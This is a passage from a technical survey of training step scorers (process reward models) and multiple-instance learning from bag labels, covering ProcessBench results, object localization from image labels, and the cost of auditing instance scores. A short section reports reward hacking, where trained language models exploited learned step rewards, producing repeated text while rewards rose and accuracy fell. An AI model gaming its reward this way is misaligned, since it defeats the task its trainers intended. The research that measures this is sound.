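In a second experiment, Jia and colleagues removed the problem of lucky answers by using PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which people had marked the first error. They labeled a solution wrong if the annotators had found any error in it, so the bag labels followed the any-positive rule by construction. They trained the scorer on these labels without the error locations. Its average F1 was 64.3, close to that of the same model trained on the full step labels and higher than with mean, attention or conjunctive pooling.

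The rise from 40.2 to 64.3 suggests that the quality of bag labels matters a great deal, but the two experiments differed in other ways too:

| | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A bag is positive if | the final answer is wrong | annotators found an error |
| Training solutions | 445,000 from Math-Shepherd | 30,000 from PRM800K |
| Backbone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
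| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average F1 | 40.2 | 64.3 |

Another test by Jia and colleagues suggests that lucky answers are a minor problem. They replaced some of the correct solutions in the second experiment with flawed ones still labelled correct. Replacing 5%, 10% or 15% reduced the average F1 to between 62.4 and 62.8, and replacing 20% reduced it to 61.95. If real lucky answers did no more harm than this, they would explain about 2 points of the 24-point gap between the two experiments.

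Real lucky answers may do more harm, however, because they are not a random sample of flawed solutions. If they were, each kind of mistake would still appear mostly in solutions labelled wrong. But solutions containing a kind of mistake that leaves the answer unchanged will nearly always be labelled correct, and more such data won't help. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same backbone on the same solutions twice, once with final-answer labels and once with labels from annotators.

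Clean bag labels also worked well outside mathematics. On reasoning in 14 fields, including law, physics and health, training on bag labels derived from step annotations gave an F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for full step supervision. Both scorers wrongly flagged errors in about two-thirds of the error-free solutions.

### Other ways to use the final answer

In conditional reward modelling, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025, *Linking Process to Outcome*) train a model to predict h(t), the probability that step t goes wrong given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that the whole solution is right is the product of the terms 1 − h(t). Final answers alone can't show which step went wrong, because swapping the values of h for two steps leaves the product unchanged. If the reward for a step is log(1 − h(t)), the rewards add up to the logarithm of that product, so the ambiguity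 is the same as in dividing a return among the steps of an episode.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also train on labels for the location of the first error. Without these labels, the accuracy of the highest-scoring solution out of 128 fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the 44.8% from taking the most common answer.

In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trains a "temporally coherent" reward model to predict its own final score at every token. Trained only on final-answer labels for maths problems, the model had an average F1 of 44.9 on ProcessBench. In the same comparison, ImplicitPRM scored 43.2 and a much larger model trained on step labels scored 78.3. ImplicitPRM scored only 32.5 in the tests by Jia and colleagues, so results from different papers can't be compared directly.

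Nikulkov points out that these scores estimate how a response will turn out, not how good it is so far, so a flawless start on a very hard problem may deserve a low score. In one example, a model lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 instead of 8. The score drops at the mistake, then partly recovers as the model gets the later numbers right, even though the list still contains an error.

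*Reasoning state propagation.* Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for self-correction. Their model predicts two probabilities for each step: bₜ, that the step breaks a valid argument, and rₜ, that it repairs an invalid one. The probability that the argument is valid after step t is

vₜ = vₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁)rₜ

For example, suppose v is 0.95 after the first step. If the second step has b = 0.9 and r = 0, v falls to about 0.10. If the third step has b = 0.1 and r = 0.8, v rises to 0.81. The final answer can therefore be right despite an error in step 2, whereas under the any-positive rule a right answer would be evidence that step 2 was correct.

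This method had an average F1 of 65.8 when trained on both step labels and final-answer labels. Fixing the repair probability at zero lowered it only to 64.5, but recognizing later repairs adds little to the score on a benchmark about first errors. With final-answer labels alone, the F1 was 56.2. These labels came from a collection whose creators had used another model to filter out doubtful solutions, and the backbone was Qwen3-4B, as in the second experiment by Jia and colleagues. A newer backbone and cleaner final-answer labels may therefore account for much of the increase from 40.2 to 64.3, even without human annotators.

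They can't be enough on their own, though. OVM, which copies the final-answer label to every step, had the same backbone and scored only 37.6. Copied labels ranked instances well in the older MIL experiments, but finding the first wrong step requires a cut-off as well as a ranking.

Some of the ability to find errors also comes from the backbone. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a 14B model to locate errors using neither step labels nor final answers. They took the training signal from the probabilities that the original language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step, with several solutions judged together. The trained model's F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench averaged 48.4 (58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8). This is higher than LCA's 40.2 from final-answer labels, although the backbone was twice as large. A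 good result on ProcessBench therefore does not necessarily show that final-answer labels taught the scorer where errors are.

### Choosing a solution and locating an error

Researchers often judge step scorers by how well they choose among complete solutions. Jia and colleagues tested their six 7B scorers this way too, with 8, 32 or 64 candidate solutions per problem from each of three language models.

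| Scorer | Accuracy of the chosen answers | F1 for locating the first error |
|---|---|---|
| LCA | 55.2% | 40.2 |
| SCAN | 54.2% | 29.1 |
| MathShepherd | 53.8% | 27.8 |
| PQM | 52.0% | 38.1 |
| ImplicitPRM | 49.6% | 32.5 |
| OmegaPRM | 46.1% | 30.8 |

SCAN ranks second at choosing answers but fifth at locating errors, while PQM ranks fourth at choosing answers and second at locating errors. The correlation between the two rankings is only 0.14. Six models are too few to establish that the relationship is weak, and the scorers also differed in whether they multiplied their step scores or took the worst one.

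Gan and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison. All but the last of these scorers have the same backbone:

| Scorer | Training labels | Accuracy of the chosen answers | F1 for locating the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVM | final answers | 73.9% | 37.6 |
| State propagation | final answers | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Ordinary step scorer | steps | 69.1% | 56.6 |
| Conditional reward model | both | 73.4% | 46.3 |
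| Ordinary step scorer | both | 73.6% | 61.5 |
| State propagation | both | 74.4% | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (7B) | steps, many more | 74.1% | 70.5 |

Six of the seven are within one percentage point of each other at choosing answers, but their F1 scores for locating errors range from 37.6 to 70.5. Adding step labels to state propagation improved answer choice by only 0.2 points but error location by 9.6. The ordinary scorer trained on steps alone was much better than OVM at locating errors but clearly worse at choosing answers.

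The ten scorers that Gadetsky and colleagues compared were even closer together. When choosing among eight solutions, they averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%, whether they had learned from human step labels, final answers or no labels at all. Perfect choices would have averaged 69.1%, so a better scorer could have done noticeably better.

Choosing a solution only requires detecting that the others contain an error somewhere, and a scorer's score for the last prefix can be enough for that. Developers who want to know which step to correct therefore can't rely on how well a scorer chooses solutions.

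### Which predictions about step rewards held

The evidence on bags suggested that a good fit to outcomes would not show that step scores are correct. The collapse under max pooling and the comparison by Gan and colleagues both clearly confirmed this prediction.

The prediction that pooling would affect step scores more than outcome predictions has only partial support. Jia and colleagues found that the pooling rule affects how well a scorer locates errors, but they did not compare the rules on outcome predictions. Nikulkov tested scores for both partial and complete responses, but changed the training loss instead of the pooling. On ordinary preference data, a 32B reward model trained in the usual way identified the better of two complete responses 93.5% of the time, but only 60.1% of the time from their first halves. Training the model to predict the final score at every token raised accuracy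 on first halves to 88.9% and left accuracy on complete responses almost unchanged, at 93.6%.

We don't know whether retrained scorers would disagree about the same steps, because the ProcessBench results are single figures without a spread across training runs. No one has directly tested the prediction that scorers would use cues that predict a wrong answer without causing it, either. Problem difficulty is an obvious candidate, and scorers that estimate the chance of eventual success use it by design.

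The last prediction, that an agent would exploit errors in the learned rewards, held in several experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on rewards from two scorers whose step labels came from Math-Shepherd's sampled continuations. The rewards rose quickly while the model's solutions filled with repeated text and its accuracy fell. This did not happen with their own conditional reward model in the same test.

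Such failures can also occur with scorers trained on human step labels. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained a 7B maths model with one, training collapsed within 50 iterations. With a scorer trained on no labels, the same model finished training with no sign of exploitation, but a general-purpose 7B model eventually learned to exploit that scorer too.

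## Choosing and checking a model when instance labels are scarce

Anyone who trains a model on bag labels has to choose among many versions, which may differ in settings, random starting point or training time. They usually hold back some labelled examples, called a validation set, and keep the version that does best on them. If these examples have only bag labels, this selects the best bag classifier and can easily miss a large improvement in the instance scores, such as the one Normal Guidance produced on chest scans.

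Jia and colleagues trained their scorer on final answers alone but used step labels to choose the temperature for its softmax-weighted-sum pooling. They explain that holding back some training solutions would not have shown which temperature locates errors best, so they tried 20 values on the MATH part of ProcessBench and used the best one in their main experiments. Higher temperatures lowered F1 on school problems and raised it on the two olympiad-level sets.

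A heatmap can also depend on when training stops. Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *ASMIL*, followed four attention-based models on two collections of slides and found that the attention weights kept shifting from one pass through the data to the next.

### Finding objects from image labels

Computer vision researchers faced this problem earlier, in weakly supervised object localization. A model learns from photographs with labels such as "duck" and must show where the duck is. The photograph is the bag and its patches are the instances. The standard method, class activation mapping (CAM), scores every patch for each class and classifies the photograph by the average score. Later methods were designed to make the map of these scores cover more of the object, and the best reported accuracy on a set of bird photographs rose from 49.4% to 62.3%.

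Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argued that much of this progress was illusory. Researchers had used location labels, sometimes from the test images, to choose settings, and this had helped some methods more than others. To compare the methods fairly, the team ran CAM and five later methods with three network designs on three datasets. For each combination, they tried 30 random settings and chose the best using the same small set of images with marked locations. CAM averaged 63.8 and the best later method 64.0. Always guessing the middle of the image scored 52.3, and on the bird photographs 66% of the random settings did worse than this guess.

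An extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), also reports how well the same models classified images:

| Method | Classification accuracy | Localization score |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 67.3 | 64.5 |
| HaS | 70.1 | 63.1 |
| ACoL | 69.6 | 60.8 |
| CutMix | 66.9 | 64.0 |
| SPG | 65.3 | 63.6 |
| ADL | 62.0 | 62.7 |

The two best classifiers were among the three worst at localization. The researchers chose the settings based on localization, so the classification figures are not the best each method could achieve.

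Choe and colleagues also argue that image labels can be insufficient in principle. Suppose a model gives the exact probability that a photograph shows a duck, given each kind of patch in it. They prove that a threshold on this probability separates object from background only if every kind of object patch scores at least as high as every kind of background patch. They suggest that ducks on lakes break this condition because duck photographs contain more water than feet, but that difference alone doesn't break it. If webbed feet appeared only in duck photographs, they would score 1, and water could not score higher. Suppose instead that geese have similar feet, and that ducks appear in 60% of photographs with webbed feet and 80% of those with water. Any threshold that keeps the feet then keeps the water as well. Adding photographs of lakes without ducks would help, for the same reason that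 photographs of forks without spoons would.

They propose letting every method use the same small set of images with marked locations, between 5 and 25 per class. Settings ranked similarly on these images and on the test images, with Kendall's tau between 0.87 and 1. A tau of 0.87 means that about 93% of pairs of settings were in the same order in both rankings.

Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, object that even these labels are usually unavailable in practice. They instead generate boxes with CLIP, a network trained on images and text from the internet, which marks the region of an image that matches the class name. The table gives the share of test images in which the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of their combined area. SAT is the newest of the eight methods they tested.

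| Method and dataset | Chosen by class labels | Chosen by human boxes | Chosen by CLIP boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, birds | 29% | 69% | 68% |
| CAM, ImageNet | 47% | 64% | 64% |
| SAT, birds | 70% | 91% | 90% |
| SAT, ImageNet | 66% | 69% | 69% |

The CLIP boxes worked almost as well as human ones, although their average overlap with the human boxes was only 64% to 69%. For the first column, the researchers had no boxes for choosing the model or for setting the threshold, which is how high a pixel must score to count as part of the object, so they set the threshold with an automatic rule. The difference in thresholds may explain much of the gap between that column and the others. With crude boxes from an older method that groups similar pixels, CAM reached 61% on birds when the researchers used the boxes only to choose the model, but 23% when they also used them to set the threshold.

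During training, localization typically peaked early and then declined while classification kept improving. Choe and colleagues warn that early localization scores fluctuate so much that the peak is mostly noise. They used the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) in their first study but now recommend the last one, which can be chosen without location labels. Murtaza and colleagues still consider selection without any location information an "open issue". CLIP can recognize birds well enough to substitute for human labels, but there may be no equally good substitute for tumours or reasoning errors.

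Medical images show the same conflict between the two tasks. *Deep Weakly-Supervised Learning Methods for Classification and Localization in Histology Images* (Rony, Belharbi and colleagues, 2019) found that several models classified tissue images very accurately but had trouble outlining the cancer. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation of Weakly-Supervised Object Localization Models for Histology* (2024) reports that choosing the checkpoint with the best localization instead of the best classification lowered classification accuracy slightly and greatly improved localization. In *Weakly-supervised High-resolution Segmentation of Mammography Images for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2021), the part of the network that kept the finest spatial detail classified less well, so the system took its classification from another part.

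### What each check can show

Several checks go beyond bag accuracy, and most of them need no instance labels.

| Check | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or inserting instances | The scores do not reflect what the model uses | Whether the model uses the right instances |
| Retraining on slightly different data | Some of the instance labels are wrong | Whether all the models share an error |
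| Planting a shortcut | The model can fall for this kind of shortcut | Whether it uses a different one |
| Labelling a sample of instances | How often the scores are wrong | Whether the result holds for other data |

Patch flipping removes instances. *Robust Multi-instance Learning with Stable Instances* (2019) does the reverse and inserts an instance x into each of the m negative bags, then averages the trained model's predictions A:

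score(x) = (1/m) Σ A(Bᵢ ∪ {x})

Under the any-positive rule, adding a key instance to any negative bag should make the bag positive. But if a model detects ink, adding a patch with green ink would also make it predict positive. The paper calls high-scoring instances "stable" rather than "causal" because a trained classifier's predictions can be wrong.

Retraining a model can reveal that there are errors without showing which predictions are wrong. If two classifiers disagree on 20% of instances, their average error is at least 10%, because exactly one of them is wrong on each of those instances. Agreement doesn't guarantee low error, since both classifiers can be wrong about the same instance.

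Cheplygina and colleagues compared the stability of older MIL methods on five datasets, including breast tissue, retinas and lung scans. They retrained each method ten times and measured agreement on the positive labels. The method with the best bag AUC was often not the most stable. MILES, which learns to classify bags and then derives instance labels, could be accurate but unstable. mi-SVM and its variants, which train an instance classifier directly, balanced accuracy and stability better. MILBoost was both inaccurate and unstable. *Learning to quantify emphysema extent* (2018) also found mi-SVM among the most stable methods, for both bag and instance labels.

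Cheplygina and colleagues suggest choosing among the methods that no other method beats on both bag AUC and stability. This requires no instance labels, and on the lung scans a choice made on the validation data would also have been a good choice on the test data. Stability alone would be a poor criterion, since a classifier that calls everything positive is perfectly stable but has a bag AUC of 0.5. However, a classifier that reliably detects green ink would do well on both measures.

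Tests that use planted shortcuts, such as Raff and Holt's unit tests, have a similar limit. A model that ignores planted green patches may still respond to a scanner artefact that was not tested, so measuring how often the scores are correct requires labelled instances.

### What an audit costs

Suppose a hospital wants to know a model's recall on tumour patches. If the true recall is r, the number of tumour patches needed to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence is

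n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / 0.05²

The required number is largest at a recall of r = 0.5, where it is 385. At a recall of 0.9, 139 would be enough, but the hospital doesn't know the recall in advance.

Most of the labelling effort goes into finding positives. If 2% of patches contain tumour, a pathologist who labels patches at random must go through about 19,000 to find 385. In the newsgroup datasets often used to test MIL methods, an average of 1.8% of posts are positive. Finding 385 positives at that rate would require labelling about 21,000 posts, five times as many as each dataset contains.

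Bag labels narrow the search for positive instances because, under the any-positive rule, all of them are in positive bags. If half of the patches come from tumour slides, searching only those slides halves the number of patches to check without introducing bias, provided that the slide labels are right.

The model's scores can reduce the cost further. Imagine 100,000 patches, of which 2,000 contain tumour. The model calls its 2,000 highest-scoring patches positive, and 1,200 of these are tumour, so its true recall is 60%. The pathologist divides the patches into three bands by score and labels a random sample from each:

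| Score band | Patches | Tumour patches | Patches labelled | Tumour patches found | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 600 | 2 |
| Middle | 8,000 | 720 | 1,600 | 144 | 5 |
| Lowest | 90,000 | 80 | 2,100 | about 2 | 43 |

The raw counts overstate the model's recall. The model detected 600 of the 746 tumour patches in the sample, or 80%, but the pathologist labelled half of the highest band and only a small part of the lowest, so the sample contains too many of the tumours that are easy for the model. To correct for this, each tumour patch is weighted by the number of patches in its band divided by the number labelled. The weighted totals for the three bands are about 1,200, 720 and 80, and the model detected only the first group, so its true recall is 60%. The margin of error is about 5 points with 4,700 labels, a quarter of the number that random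 labelling would need.

Skipping the lowest band can make the recall estimate far too high, even though 2,100 labels there turn up only about two tumours. In this example, skipping it would change the estimate only to 62.5%. But if the model consistently gave low scores to one type of tumour, the band might contain 900 tumour patches instead of 80. The true recall would then be 43%, while an audit without that band would still give 62.5%.

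These figures assume that the model's errors on different patches are independent, but patches from the same slide resemble each other. If the 385 tumour patches came in groups of ten per slide, and the model's successes within a slide had a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction would multiply the number needed by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to nearly 1,100. The same number of patches is therefore more informative when spread over more slides.

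### Using instance labels for training

Labelled instances may be more useful for training a model than for choosing its settings. Choe and colleagues trained a simple network only on the small set of images with marked locations. It averaged 72.3, compared with 64.5 for CAM, which had learned from many more images and used the marked ones to choose its settings. On two of the three datasets, training on one marked image per class was enough to beat CAM. This comparison somewhat favours direct training, because one image for each of 200 bird species provides 200 examples of birds.

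Several pathology methods combine bag and instance labels. Tourniaire, Ilie and colleagues, in *Attention-based Multiple Instance Learning with Mixed Supervision on the Camelyon16 Dataset*, report that outlining the tumours on even a small proportion of the slides improved both slide classification and tumour localization. *MS-CLAM* uses a similar mix to improve the localization of an attention-based model. *Ranking-Aware Multiple Instance Learning for Histopathology Slide Classification* trains the model to give patches inside a pathologist's outline more attention than those outside it, and it needs outlines on only some of the slides. According to *Hybrid Supervision Learning for Pathology Whole Slide Image Classification* (2021), combining many slide labels with a few detailed outlines worked much better than using either alone. In language-model reasoning, Gan and colleagues' state-propagation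 scorer also improved with this kind of mix.

It also matters which bags the expert labels. Carbonneau, Granger and Gagnon (2017), in *Bag-Level Aggregation for Multiple Instance Active Learning in Instance Classification Problems*, let a learner that knew all the bag labels ask for the instance labels of one bag at a time. They chose whole bags because an expert often needs the surroundings of a piece of tissue to judge it. One of their two methods picks the bag with the greatest total uncertainty:

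uncertainty(B) = Σ exp(−2|f(x)|)

Here f(x) is the instance classifier's score, which is zero at the boundary between positive and negative. A bag with one instance scoring 0 and four scoring 3 has a total of 1.01. A bag with five instances scoring 0.5 has a total of 1.84, so the expert labels the second bag first.

They tested this on 58 problems with photographs, bird recordings and newsgroup posts. By one measure of performance on test instances, the method needed fewer labelled bags than random choice on all but one problem. Their other method looks for clusters of instances with conflicting labels, and random choice needed up to 23 more bags, out of 40, to match it. But they chose the classifier's settings using the true instance labels, which a real user would not have.

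Labels collected this way are unsuitable for an audit, which needs a separate random sample. The method selects difficult bags, and because it always takes the one with the highest total, there are no selection probabilities from which to calculate weights. The model has also trained on those instances.

### Matching the evidence to the use

If the scores serve only to rank whole episodes or choose among complete solutions, bag labels are the right thing to test them against. Testing on new episodes with known outcomes will show how well the ranking works, and errors about single steps matter only if they change the ranking. The test episodes should come from the same source as those the model will rank.

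Correct step rewards are neither necessary nor sufficient for training a good policy. Potential-based shaping can make every step reward wrong without changing the best policy, while the robot arm learned to spin even though its reward model predicted preferences very well. The most direct evidence that the rewards work is the trained agent's performance on the real task. Any audit of the step rewards should include episodes from late in training, because by then the agent may be visiting states absent from the original data.

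Blaming a particular step requires labelled steps. Labelling can take less work for reasoning chains than for slides, because final answers show which chains are wrong and nearly every wrong chain has exactly one first error. A random sample of 385 wrong chains is therefore enough to estimate how often a scorer finds that error. Someone still has to read each chain, and chains that reach the right answer despite a flawed step need a separate sample. The chains must also come from the kind of problem on which people will use the scorer, since the scorer trained by Jia and colleagues found errors far less often in olympiad-level problems than in school problems.
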